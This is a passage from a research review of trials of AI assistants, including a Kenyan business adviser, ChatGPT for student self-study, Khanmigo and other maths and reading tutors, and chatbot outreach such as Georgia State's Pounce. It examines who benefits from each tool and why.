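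Otis and colleagues report in MIT Sloan Management Review that one stronger owner, who ran an internet café, started renting out gaming accessories. Another, who ran a car wash, introduced a detergent that was in demand and sold cold drinks to waiting customers. One weaker owner reported discounting some products and painting the shop to advertise it. Price cuts can easily reduce profit. A shop that buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 makes 20 shillings. After a 10% discount it makes 10, so it has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit.

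The researchers conclude that the owners differed in judgement. For any particular business, some of the adviser's suggestions were good and others were harmful, and stronger owners were better at choosing among them and carrying them out. In the trials of writing and customer support, users had less to judge because the AI's output was mostly usable without changes.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on profits. In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, Otis and colleagues instead attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder problems. As planned, they also used survey questions to test seven possible mechanisms, including management practices, time management and innovation, and found no consistent pattern.

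The figures on discounts raise another doubt. Among owners without the adviser, 55% of the stronger ones mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of the weaker ones. With the adviser, weaker owners mentioned them about as often as stronger owners without it. Discounts and adverts cannot be bad in themselves, although they may have suited the stronger businesses better. Money could matter too, because renting out gaming accessories means buying them first, whereas anyone can cut prices. An owner with no savings may have been able to follow fewer of the suggestions.

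One of the two conversations that the researchers published in full was with a milk seller whose business was below the median. The seller had lost customers after raising prices and asked what else to sell. The seller chose other dairy products from five suggestions, and later reported that suppliers were unreliable and customers did not like the new products. The seller's yoghurt failed, and the seller returned again to ask for more ideas.

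The other conversation was with the owner of a fast-food stall next to a minibus terminus, whose business was above the median. The owner objected that a special menu would raise prices for customers on low and middle incomes, and that passengers passing through might not be a reliable guide to what the stall should sell every day. The owner later tried a special menu, reported fair returns and asked whether to go further. These two examples do not show how common either approach was, because the researchers picked them.

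The milk seller showed plenty of initiative by asking for help, trying something new and persisting after it failed. Bandura counts thinking ahead about likely outcomes as part of agency, so the ability to choose well among suggestions may be part of it too. But an owner can start, ask and persist without that ability. Getting the weaker owners in this trial to ask was not the main problem.

The adviser did little to make up for differences in users' judgement. Its instructions were to find out about the business first, but in the two published conversations it asked for details only once, and even then it listed its suggestions without waiting for an answer.

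The trial is much weaker evidence about hesitant users. Everyone in it already ran a business, had answered an advert and had completed three surveys, and the researchers kept reminding them to use the adviser. Without this selection and prompting, far fewer than nine in ten might have tried it, and a gap between people who take initiative and people who do not might also have appeared.

Participants in a pilot in rural Rwanda were less self-selected. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, offered 832 recipients a ChatGPT-based chatbot on WhatsApp and let them ask about anything. As the charity expected, recipients asked about its programme, spending plans and basic business advice, but they also asked about family conflicts, sick children and market prices. They sent 21,000 messages between November 2025 and April 2026, or about 25 for each person offered the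 chatbot.

People often wrote during working hours and at night, which GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* attributes partly to having time to think and ask questions in private. The pilot shows that very poor people can find many uses for an assistant. But many people could have sent no messages even though the average was 25, and GiveDirectly did not compare recipients' lives with those of people without a chatbot.

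### Students who taught themselves with ChatGPT

The Kenyan researchers had to infer differences in judgement from what owners did. Anand and Idan tried to measure something similar directly, in their experiment with 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates. Working alone, the students had three days to learn as much as they could about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and had to study for at least three hours a day.

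One randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The other could use textbooks, YouTube, classmates or anything else except ChatGPT and similar models. Beforehand, everyone took a 15-question test, and the researchers classed those with fewer than eight correct answers as novices. Everyone who finished earned $50, and the top 10% on the final exam earned another $150.

On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 0.56 out of 1 and the other group 0.48. Students with higher grades did not gain significantly more from ChatGPT than others (p = 0.59), nor did those who had done better on the first test (p = 0.2). Skill at questioning ChatGPT and checking its answers predicted larger gains. Novices with a lot of this skill gained the most, while those with little gained much less.

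In both the Kenyan and Texas experiments, some people gained much more than others from the same assistant, apparently because they handled its answers better. Past business performance predicted the gain in Kenya, but past grades and knowledge did not predict it in Texas. This may be because business profits reflect judgement more than university grades do. The Texas experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect of prior knowledge. In an exploratory analysis, the Texas students who knew least at the start seemed to get no clear advantage from ChatGPT over ordinary study materials.

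It is unclear how Anand and Idan measured interaction skill, which is a serious weakness. They list it among the things students rated about themselves in a survey before the study, but in their results they write that they inferred it from behaviour, not from students' ratings. A student's own rating may partly reflect confidence, which Bandura would expect to affect how much effort they make. If the researchers judged the skill from behaviour during the study, it could partly be a result of learning well rather than a cause.

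Students who liked using AI were not always good at it. When asked which resources they preferred for studying, 69% chose language models, but the correlation between this preference and interaction skill was only 0.26. Some skilled students preferred to learn in other ways, and many of them went to lectures even when they didn't have to.

More students also dropped out of the group without ChatGPT (20) than the group with it (9). Most of the 20 blamed illness or their schedule, but Anand and Idan think the lack of ChatGPT reduced their motivation. If so, access to an assistant might help people persist, but some students may just have been disappointed not to get the tool they wanted.

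The exam results cover only the students who finished, so dropout could have biased them in either direction. If weaker students left the group without ChatGPT, that group's average was too high, and ChatGPT's real advantage was larger than it appears. If stronger students left it, for example because they were busier, the real advantage was smaller.

### Help with finding what to ask

Anand and Idan also tested two ways to help novices. One group of novices using ChatGPT got a roadmap that listed the essential topics in a sensible order. Another had to study for four hours a day instead of three. The table compares their exam scores with those of novices who had only ChatGPT.

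| Novices using ChatGPT | Average score | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Topic roadmap | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| One more hour a day | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The roadmap seems to have helped mostly students below the average. A student one standard deviation below the average scored about 0.16 without it and 0.31 with it, while a student one standard deviation above scored about 0.60 either way. It also seemed to help students with low interaction skill the most.

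Both the rise in the average and the larger benefit for less skilled students had p-values between 0.05 and 0.10, so neither meets the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The researchers divided 179 students among seven groups, so each group was probably small, and they did not test whether chance could explain the drop in the spread. The result is not firm, but it is promising enough to justify a larger trial.

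The extra hour made no difference, which fits the suspicion that the slower participants in the Argentine trial did better because they were conscientious, not because they took longer. Anand and Idan also let a fourth group of novices study together but do not report how that group did. They recommend 60 to 90 minutes of training in using AI but did not test such training.

*Mapping AI into Production*, a trial with 515 high-growth startups, also gave some participants guidance on where to use AI, by describing how other firms had reorganised their work around it. On average, these startups found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

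That contrasts with the lack of an average effect in Kenya. A firm has to discover where AI is useful in its work, an obstacle the researchers call the "mapping problem". Examples from other firms may have shown the founders some of these uses and steered them away from poor ideas. Founders of high-growth startups probably also had more money and expertise than the Kenyan owners to act on what they learned.

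The gains were largest at the 90th percentile of revenue and above, so the most successful startups that got the information were far ahead of the most successful ones that did not. We cannot tell whether the information helped firms that were already ahead, because the comparison does not show which startups would have done best without it. But it suggests that a large average benefit can come with a wider spread in revenue.

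The assistant's design may also matter. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system called Vantage in summer programmes run by the Network for Teaching Entrepreneurship. Students worked through realistic business scenarios with simulated AI teammates designed to make them practise skills such as critical thinking and collaboration. Their final business plans scored significantly higher than those of students who had standard AI tools. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and a better plan does not necessarily lead to a better business.

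Klinger (2024), who works on AI mentors for small firms, makes a similar point in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*. He compares the Kenyan adviser to a brainstorming engine, which produces many ideas and leaves the owner to filter them. He adds that Nicholas Otis was working on another trial, with a differently designed mentor and a similar population, and that its results were "actually quite different". Klinger gives no figures, so this is only a hint that the adviser's design partly caused the losses among weaker owners.

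Several other trials should provide better evidence. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, describes one that compares recorded lessons (short dramas about a woman making business decisions), a voice chatbot that answers any question in Kiswahili, and both together. This could show whether business owners gain more from set lessons or from asking their own questions. The AEA RCT Registry lists a trial of voice training and generative AI for self-employed people in Tanzania that runs until the end of 2026. Another trial, registered in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026), measures business practices as well as sales and profits.

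### Adding a human coach

Holtz told Columbia Business School that people need some knowledge to make good use of AI advice, and that there is "some evidence" that human coaches can help those who lack it, but he did not name a study. In the magazine article, he and his colleagues recommend human support for high-stakes decisions, checklists, and warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins. They also suggest giving the AI more information about the user's finances and competitors so that it can filter out generic advice itself.

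A coach could help where the weaker Kenyan owners seem to have gone wrong. A coach who knows the local market might ask how many more customers a discount would have to attract, or advise a milk seller to try a few pots of yoghurt before ordering a crate. A coach can also notice when an owner has stopped trying, which an adviser that only replies to messages cannot do.

The direct evidence is thin. *AI That Helps Us Help Each Other* (2025) describes a system meant to make meetings between novice entrepreneurs and their mentor more effective. Eleven novices and one mentor used it in real 30- to 60-minute coaching sessions, and the researchers interviewed the novices before and after to learn what effect the system had. The study can help improve the design of such a system, but it cannot show that the system makes businesses more successful, because it had few participants, no comparison group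 and no data on sales or profits.

Other support comes from an article from the Partnership for Economic Inclusion (PEI, 2026), which draws on 15 years of work in anti-poverty programmes. It describes human support as a decisive factor and suggests that the best coach is someone from the same community. The article reports practitioners' experience of coaching in general, not a test of coaching combined with AI.

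Educate!, which runs business bootcamps for young people in Kenya, added an AI coach to a programme run by people. Its 2025 evaluations found that many new businesses faltered over time. Educate! attributes this to a lack of continuing support and of insight into what makes a business profitable, not to a lack of drive. The coach, which young people can reach by WhatsApp or text message, is meant to support them after the bootcamp ends.

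Educate!'s diagnosis fits the Kenyan trial, where weaker owners also had the drive to ask questions and act on the answers. But Educate! has a product to promote, and it has not published results on whether the coach raises incomes. None of these projects compared owners who had only an AI adviser with owners who also had a human coach.

Cost is a good reason to run that comparison. Holtz estimates that the Kenyan adviser cost only a few dollars per person once the team had built it, a tiny fraction of the cost of the initiative training in Togo. If a few short conversations with a coach were enough to prevent the losses among weaker owners, the adviser and coaching together could still be far cheaper than traditional training.

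## Khanmigo: a school tutor that students rarely asked for help

School pupils rarely choose their software, whereas the Kenyan business owners had answered an advert. A classroom therefore better shows what people do with an assistant they didn't look for. Schools also had a version of this problem long before chatbots.

### The 5 percent problem

Makers of maths practice software often publish impressive results. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free lessons and exercises online, studied pupils in 99 American school districts and reported in 2022 that those who used its site as recommended gained 0.26 standard deviations (SD). Studies of three competing programs, DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, found gains of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.14 SD, again among pupils who followed the recommendations. In Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt, who writes about tutoring, pointed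 out that only 4.7% of pupils used Khan Academy for the recommended minimum of 30 minutes a week. The shares for the other programs were similarly low.

If the other 95% gained nothing, the average gain across all pupils would be about 0.012 SD (0.26 × 0.047), too small for a school to notice. The software may not have caused even the 0.26 SD gain, because pupils who practise every week when most of their classmates do not might also do well with a paper workbook.

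Evidence on who these pupils are is mixed. A 2022 study of another program, Zearn, in Washington, DC found that the heaviest users were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in richer areas, but Khan Academy's study found no particular pattern. Low use does not necessarily mean low initiative. A Harvard study of DreamBox found that teachers' and schools' practices explained more of the differences in use than pupils' preferences did.

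Some programs also made it hard to get help. Holt describes a classroom where pupils avoided the explanatory videos because the program counted watching one as a hint and took points off. In another classroom, a girl clicked on each answer in turn because she did not understand the instruction to "isolate the variable", and the program had no way to explain it. A conversational tutor could have explained the phrase in seconds if she had asked.

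Khan Academy launched Khanmigo, an AI tutor, in 2023, after OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-4. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, predicted that every student on the planet would get an excellent personal tutor.

### The Tennessee trial

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo over two school years (2024 to 2026) in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The schools already ran daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight, for pupils who were behind in maths. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades carried on as before, with small-group teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the 18 schools, other maths software without conversational AI.

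This setup removed most of the obstacles that keep pupils from using software. The sessions were compulsory, an adult supervised them, and the program chose exercises at each pupil's level. Khanmigo was one click away on the exercise page, next to suggested questions and a prominent "Tutor Me" button. The only initiative left to pupils was asking for help.

Khanmigo replies with hints and questions instead of answers, an approach supported by Bastani and colleagues (2025). They found that high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on an exam taken without it, while students given a version limited to tutoring did not do worse.

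Pupils in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week, close to the amount Khan Academy recommends. Over the two years, they gained about 0.06 SD more per school year in maths than pupils in the other grades. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. These intent-to-treat estimates include pupils who caught up and left the remedial sessions, who made up 40% of the sample by the last term. For pupils who attended throughout the second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD.

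The two-year gain of 0.06 SD falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the difference between the two years could be chance. But the programme cost only about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring adds 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year and costs several thousand dollars.

The trial alone cannot separate the AI's effect from that of the exercises, because the chosen grades got both together. Oreopoulos and Low therefore compared their results with a study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo by Eames and colleagues (2026). In Tennessee, each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. Eames and colleagues found a gain per hour of 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. Practice alone could therefore explain the whole gain in Tennessee.

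That comparison is rough because the margin of error on the Tennessee figure runs from about zero to 0.015 SD per hour, so the tutor could have added something. Among pupils who had the tutor, those who chatted with it more did not score higher once the researchers accounted for how many skills they had mastered. But pupils chose how much to chat, so this is weak evidence too. The best reason to think the tutor added little is that pupils seldom used it.

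### What pupils wrote to the tutor

For the second year, the researchers matched pupils' messages to their exercise records. The data cover 563 pupils and about 100,000 exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.

Almost all pupils (96%) messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. These figures count clicks on suggested questions as messages, so they overstate how often pupils wrote their own. When pupils did message Khanmigo after a mistake, they sent a median of three messages and an average of 6.5.

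The table shows what the messages contained. The examples are the researchers' paraphrases.

| Type of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the tutor's question, with little or no explanation | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested question | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Low effort, including requests for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
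| Off task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

The bare answers could come from pupils doing as little as possible, but a tutor that keeps asking questions will naturally get short answers. Messages containing questions or reasoning are a clearer sign of engagement. The average pupil sent only about 24 of these over the year, while working through 178 exercise sessions.

Nearly every pupil used Khanmigo at least once, but uses per starter, one of the three numbers multiplied earlier, were low. An evaluator who checked only whether pupils had ever used it would have missed this. The weaker Kenyan owners seem to have had trouble choosing among suggestions, but most pupils in Tennessee did not reach the point of having suggestions to choose from.

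Oreopoulos and Low suggest that asking takes effort immediately while the benefit comes later, that pupils fall back on routine, and that many people avoid seeking help. They measured none of these. The working-class pupils Calarco studied also seldom asked for help, although their teachers were in the room and wanted them to.

Some students may also have tried Khanmigo and reasonably decided that it wasn't worth the trouble. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana, told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that her students found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and would not give the answer. The interview, republished in WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, also quotes Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, who said that the AI can only respond to what students ask and that "Students aren't great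 at asking questions well." Some students may therefore be willing to ask for help but not know enough to ask a useful question.

### Who used it most, and who gained

The tenth of pupils who used Khanmigo most messaged it in at least half of the sessions in which they made a mistake, while the tenth who used it least did so in fewer than 4%. Oreopoulos and Low do not report how the heavy users had scored in maths beforehand, so the trial does not show whether stronger or weaker pupils asked for more help.

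The researchers do report whether the whole programme helped some pupils more than others. Pupils who started one SD higher gained 0.013 SD more per term, with a margin of error of about 0.08 SD either way, twice the programme's average effect. The gap between stronger and weaker pupils in the remedial sessions could therefore have widened or narrowed without the trial detecting it. The researchers also found no significant differences by sex, race or eligibility for free school meals, but these estimates are imprecise too.

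Eames and colleagues found that weaker pupils gained less from each hour on Khan Academy. But the Tennessee schools offered the programme only to pupils who were behind, so even a small average gain should have brought those pupils slightly closer to the rest of their grade. If it had been a website open to everyone, the keenest pupils might well have practised most.

### Opening the tutor automatically

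On 29 January 2026, in the middle of the second year, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened by itself shortly after an exercise page loaded, without a click. If having to click had been putting pupils off, they should have written more after the change. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in the share of sessions with a message, the share of mistakes followed by a message, or the number of messages per exchange.

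Test scores rose most in the term after the change, by 0.07 SD, but the differences between the five terms could all be chance. The new default is an unlikely cause of the rise because pupils wrote no more than before. The study compared results before and after the change in one district, so it could have missed a small effect. Still, it suggests that having to click to open the tutor was not the main obstacle. Even with the tutor already open, pupils had to notice that they were confused and say what confused them, or at least pick a suggested question.

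Khan reached a similar conclusion about the first version. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he told Chalkbeat. He compared Khanmigo to a teacher who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help, which some will do but most won't. According to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* (2026), around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. The 96% in Tennessee is far higher, probably in part because those pupils had compulsory sessions, although the two figures may not count use in the same way.

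Khan Academy decided in January 2025 to rebuild both its site and the tutor, according to its *Built in the Open*. THE Journal's *Khan Academy Revamps Platform for School Districts* (2025) reported in October that districts were piloting the new version. All partner districts were due to get it in the summer of 2026, after the Tennessee trial had ended.

The redesigned Khanmigo guides pupils through assignments and offers help while they work on a problem, so they no longer have to think of the right question. Its support changes after an attempt and depends on whether the pupil is learning a skill for the first time or reviewing it. If a pupil appears from their record to lack an earlier skill, Khanmigo can offer a review, which partly serves the same purpose as the list of topics given to novices in the Texas experiment.

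The tutor also prompts students to explain how they reached an answer. Sal Khan writes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that students no longer have to recognise that they need help and know how to ask for it. They can still choose whether to respond to the prompts.

The early results provide little evidence about whether this works. Khan Academy reports a six-percentage-point improvement from its latest changes, which it says will increase the number of students who learn from each tutoring interaction. This does not show whether more students take part in those interactions. Khan Academy also reports promising early findings on whether students can solve the next problem on their own.

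In its reply to the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy accepted that pupils had used Khanmigo infrequently. It said that pupils were reluctant to seek help, that a design that waited for them to ask had made this worse, and that it had rebuilt the tutor for this reason. The explanation is plausible, but the January change is a reason for caution, because it also made Khanmigo harder to overlook and pupils did not respond.

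### A tutor that starts after a mistake

Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in which pupils did not start the conversation. In five British secondary schools, a maths platform opened a chat whenever a pupil's answer to a diagnostic question revealed a misconception. Pupils did at least as well with messages that an AI drafted and a human tutor checked as they did with a human tutor alone.

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), with about 7,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County. In one maths lesson in March 2026, pupils used NUMI, a practice program the researchers built for the experiment. All pupils got videos, exercises and worked solutions, and a randomly chosen half also got an AI tutor. After a pupil's first wrong answer, the tutor named the likely misconception and began going through the solution, asking a question at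 each step. After later mistakes, it alternated between doing this and showing the solution. Pupils could skip the walkthrough, but they did not have to ask for it.

The researchers also required a randomly chosen half of the pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. They hoped this would give pupils a reason to use the tutor, because those who just copied an answer would still be stuck on the next question. The table includes only pupils with this requirement and compares those who had AI with those who didn't. The last two rows come from a short test about a week later.

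| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer correct after a mistake | 31.7% | 40.2% |
| Attempts needed to get the next correct answer | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Minutes until the next correct answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Correct a week later, on the first exercise they had practised | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| Correct a week later, on a topic they had not practised | 33.9% | 34.1% |

The tutor helped pupils recover from mistakes in fewer attempts, though they took longer. These comparisons include only pupils who made a mistake, and the tutor affected who did, partly because a "Help me get started" button let pupils get a hint before answering. The researchers found that this button explained most of the small advantage after a mistake on the first question. After a mistake on the second, pupils with AI were about 6 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, even under their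 most pessimistic assumption.

The learning gain was modest. A week later, the difference was about three points on the exercise that the researchers considered the cleanest test, with a p-value of 0.065, just above the usual threshold for significance. Across both exercises that pupils had practised, the difference was about two points per question and not significant. The three-point gain came from the harder topics, where the gain was about six points. There was no gain on the easier topics.

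The tutor did little for pupils who did not have the three-in-a-row rule. The rule alone raised the share of pupils who got three in a row by 29 percentage points, but they did no better on the later test. Pupils seem to have needed both a reason to keep going and help when they got stuck. However, those with both the tutor and the rule got through fewer questions and had less time for later material.

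Oreopoulos and colleagues also split the pupils with the rule by their earlier maths scores, where these were available. The AI's estimated effect on later scores was a gain of 3.0 points for the stronger half and 0.5 points for the weaker half, but neither gain was statistically significant, nor was the difference between them. The experiment does not show that a tutor that starts by itself helps weaker pupils more. If anything, the results suggest that it helps stronger pupils more.

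NUMI pupils used the help they got more readily than Khanmigo pupils did. Among those with the tutor and the rule, 36% clicked "Help me get started" on their first question, and 42% typed at least one substantive message about maths during the lesson. But these figures come from a single lesson with a new program, while the Khanmigo figures cover a whole school year. Pupils can easily find a tool more interesting in its first hour than in its thirtieth week.

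A longer trial should show whether that matters. According to AEA RCT Registry's *NUMI* (2026), the researchers planned to have about 1,800 pupils use NUMI weekly during the 2026–27 school year. Each pupil will have the AI tutor in one of the first two terms but not the other, and the researchers will vary features such as the tutor's tone and how it prompts pupils to respond. The main outcome is a test of what pupils remember two to four weeks later.

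### Adults who get pupils to use the tutor

A school can also have a person encourage pupils to use the tutor, rather than changing the tutor itself. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) tried this with an AI reading tutor in two American school districts. More than 80% of the pupils in the study came from low-income families. In one district, 174 children in grades 1 to 5 used the tutor in an after-school programme, and in the other, 181 children in grades 1 to 3 used it during the school day. The researchers randomly assigned some of the children to work in small groups with a helper, who was either a member of the after-school staff or a middle school student who was good at English.

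The helpers talked with the children, encouraged them, fixed technical problems and spent a few minutes at the end reflecting on the session, but they did not teach reading. This left about 15 minutes for the AI tutor, while children without a helper were supposed to use it for the full 30.

Without a helper, 39% of children in the first district and 47% in the second never used the tutor at all. Average use was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week, though the schools had set aside time for two half-hour sessions. In weeks when children used it, they spent 13 minutes on it in the first district and 26 in the second, so the main difficulty was getting them to start. Helpers did not raise the share of children who ever used the tutor, but they added about one minute a week in the first district, a marginally significant increase, and 4.4 minutes in the second. Children with helpers also read 71% and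 80% more stories, but from a very low starting point.

Reading scores did not improve. Over the whole study, the helpers added about 22 minutes of use per child in the first district and 98 minutes in the second. The tutor's maker says children need at least 30 minutes a week to benefit. Carly Robinson, who led the study, told Chalkbeat that the researchers "never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether the tutor works. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* reports that the researchers do not know why use was so low. Teachers may have sent children to do something else, in which case the low use would be weak evidence about the children's initiative.

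Robinson and colleagues also report who used the tutor, which the Tennessee trial does not. Among children without a helper, those who used it tended to have higher reading scores and were less likely to receive special education services than those who never opened it. If the tutor works, it would therefore have widened the gap between the two groups. The plan was for every child in the study to use it, but schools may have deliberately excused some children with special needs.

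*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI, reports a randomised trial in which teachers made an AI tutor part of ordinary maths lessons. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini assistant that coaches pupils through problems, in half of their weekly maths lessons. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in those classes than in the others, which Google equates to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries.

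Pupils used the tool much more each week than pupils in the American trials. The researchers asked for 12 hours of use in total, and Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* reports that the average pupil used it for 15, or nearly two hours a week. In Tennessee, pupils in the chosen grades averaged about 11 hours on Khan Academy in the whole second year, and spent most of that time without messaging Khanmigo. Robinson's children averaged only a few minutes a week.

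This comparison suggests that teachers can largely solve the problem of pupils not starting, but the trials differ in too many other ways to prove it. The Sierra Leonean pupils were older than Robinson's and studied a different subject, and an hour with a good tutor may help more where schools have fewer teachers and textbooks. Google also ran the trial of its own product, but the researchers registered their plans beforehand, and 1,637 of the 1,763 pupils took the final test, according to the AEA RCT Registry.

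Pupils who were stronger at maths gained most, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the results (Ghahramani (2026), *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). Their teachers had brought the tool into lessons for everyone, so this difference probably has little to do with who chose to open it. Stronger pupils may have understood its explanations better or asked it better questions. They did not necessarily have more initiative, and weaker pupils may still have learned more than they would have without the tool.

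In Sierra Leone, getting everyone to use the tutor raised the average but widened the gap in maths, whereas equal use narrowed the gap in the invented example at the start. An hour with the tutor seems to have helped the pupils who were behind less than it helped the others. A teacher can at least see which pupils are struggling and spend more time with them. Adults outside school have no lesson in which they are given an assistant, and many may never open one unless somebody contacts them first, for example by text message.

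## Chatbots and schemes that contact people first

Universities began sending such messages years before ChatGPT existed. In the United States, between 10% and 20% of school leavers who intend to go to college do not turn up in the autumn. Over the summer they have to apply for financial aid, send a final school transcript, prove they are vaccinated and arrange to pay tuition, and many get stuck on one of these steps. Researchers call this "summer melt". It is more common among students from poorer families and those whose parents did not go to college.

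### Pounce

Georgia State University in Atlanta was losing up to 18% of the students who had said they would attend. In 2016 it introduced a chatbot called Pounce, which texted admitted students from April to August. Pounce used the university's records to send messages about filing the aid form only to students who had not filed it. Students could text questions back at any hour, and Pounce searched a store of prepared answers. If it found no match, it emailed a member of staff, whose reply was sent to the student and added to the store.

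*Conditions under which college students can be responsive to text-based nudging* (Page, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which a randomly chosen half of 7,489 admitted students got Pounce's messages. About a quarter of the 7,489 had already committed to Georgia State. Among these, 84.6% of students without Pounce enrolled on time, and Pounce raised the share by 3.3 percentage points. That is about a fifth of the committed students who would otherwise not have enrolled on time, though the margin of error on the increase runs from almost zero to about six points. Some of the extra students would otherwise have gone to a two-year college. The share of committed students who enrolled at any college rose by only 1.4 points, which could be chance.

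Pounce made almost no difference to enrollment among students who had not committed to Georgia State. About 25% of them enrolled without the messages, and the share was 0.6 percentage points higher with the messages. Many had probably chosen another university.

Uptake was high because students did not have to look for the service. About 85% of those who got messages replied at least once, and fewer than 7% asked Pounce to stop. The software cost $7 to $15 per student per year plus some staff time, whereas earlier schemes in which counsellors contacted students individually cost $100 to $200.

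First-generation students, whose parents had not been to college, got more help than others with the financial aid steps, but their gain in enrolment was about the same. In a similar trial with 4,442 students at another university, first-generation students clearly gained most. The chatbot there raised the share who accepted a student loan by eight percentage points among first-generation students and by four points overall, and it raised first-generation students' enrolment by three points. Other students may hear about such steps at home, as Calarco's middle-class pupils heard at home about asking for help.

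### Reminders for students already enrolled

Georgia State then tried the chatbot on enrolled students, 13,657 at its four-year campus in 2018–19 and 11,561 at its two-year colleges in 2020–21, Page and colleagues report. Enrolled students have to renew their aid application every year, and about 10% of first-year students with a Pell grant (a federal grant for students on low incomes) fail to do so despite good academic standing. They lose $3,550 on average.

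By the end of the spring term, students who got the messages were 1.5 points more likely to have filed the form at the four-year campus and 3 points more likely at the two-year colleges. They were also about two points more likely to have registered for the next autumn. But messages that encouraged students to see an adviser or go to tutoring had little or no effect, and the messages as a whole had little or no effect on grades or credits. Page and colleagues conclude that outreach works best for urgent, clearly defined tasks, such as clearing a debt that would stop a student from registering.

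The longest trial found much the same. Mata, Russell and Page (2026), in *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence*, followed 8,708 students at California State University, Northridge for four years. In the first year, texting new students who had not signed up for classes increased the share signed up by mid-August by 34 percentage points. By mid-September the difference was two points, since most of the students who weren't texted had signed up by then. The texts mostly made students act sooner. Over the four years they had no detectable effect on grades, credits, staying enrolled or graduating, although the trial was large enough to detect quite small effects.

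Northridge also tailored fewer of its campaigns over time. In the first year, about 36% went only to the students they concerned, compared with 6% in 2022–23. Tailoring required data from several offices, which staff found hard to keep collecting. General messages may help less, which could partly explain why the later results were so weak.

No more than 4% of students a year opted out of the chatbot, which Mata and colleagues take as a sign that students valued it. This is weak evidence, because people who seldom get round to signing up for things may also seldom get round to leaving them.

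### A chatbot for a single course

Passing a course takes months of work, so it is harder to influence than filing a form. *Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in two large online courses at Georgia State, with 1,568 students in American government and 915 in microeconomics. A randomly chosen half got two or three texts a week that listed the week's work, pointed out missing assignments and offered encouragement. Students could text questions back, and a teaching assistant checked the chatbot's answers every day. The other half still got the instructors' emails and the university's general chatbot, so the trial measures only what the course messages added.

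Students who got the texts were four percentage points more likely to earn an A or a B than the others, 61% of whom did. Their average numerical grade did not rise by a statistically significant amount. They were also about two points more likely to attend tutoring for the course, from a baseline of 7% in government and 2.4% in microeconomics. Attending tutoring accounts for only about a tenth of the rise in A and B grades.

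The gains were largest for women in microeconomics. Their final grades were seven points higher on a 100-point scale than those of women without the chatbot, and they were 11 percentage points more likely to earn an A or a B, while men gained nothing. Meyer and colleagues cite research in which women underestimate their performance in subjects associated with men. Regular updates on their progress might correct that, but the trial did not test this explanation. In the government course, women did not benefit noticeably more than men, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

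There were few clear differences by income, race or parents' education. An early press release, PR Newswire's *Colleges Can Now Access Research-Backed Virtual TA to Boost Success*, quoted a Georgia State professor who said that first-generation students in the course had gained most. The full results do not support that claim. The texts raised grades mainly in the middle of the range, with no clear gain among students with the lowest grades, who were most at risk of failing.

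Students who received the messages did no better in their other courses that term or in their courses the next term. The messages replaced some of the initiative that studying alone requires, but they do not seem to have taught students to take initiative, unlike the much more intensive training in Togo.

To get practice questions from the government chatbot before an exam, students still had to text it a command. In a survey that about half the students answered, 65% of those with the chatbot knew about this feature but only 38% had used it. Nearly nine in ten of those who used it found it helpful.

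### Three ways to join a free service

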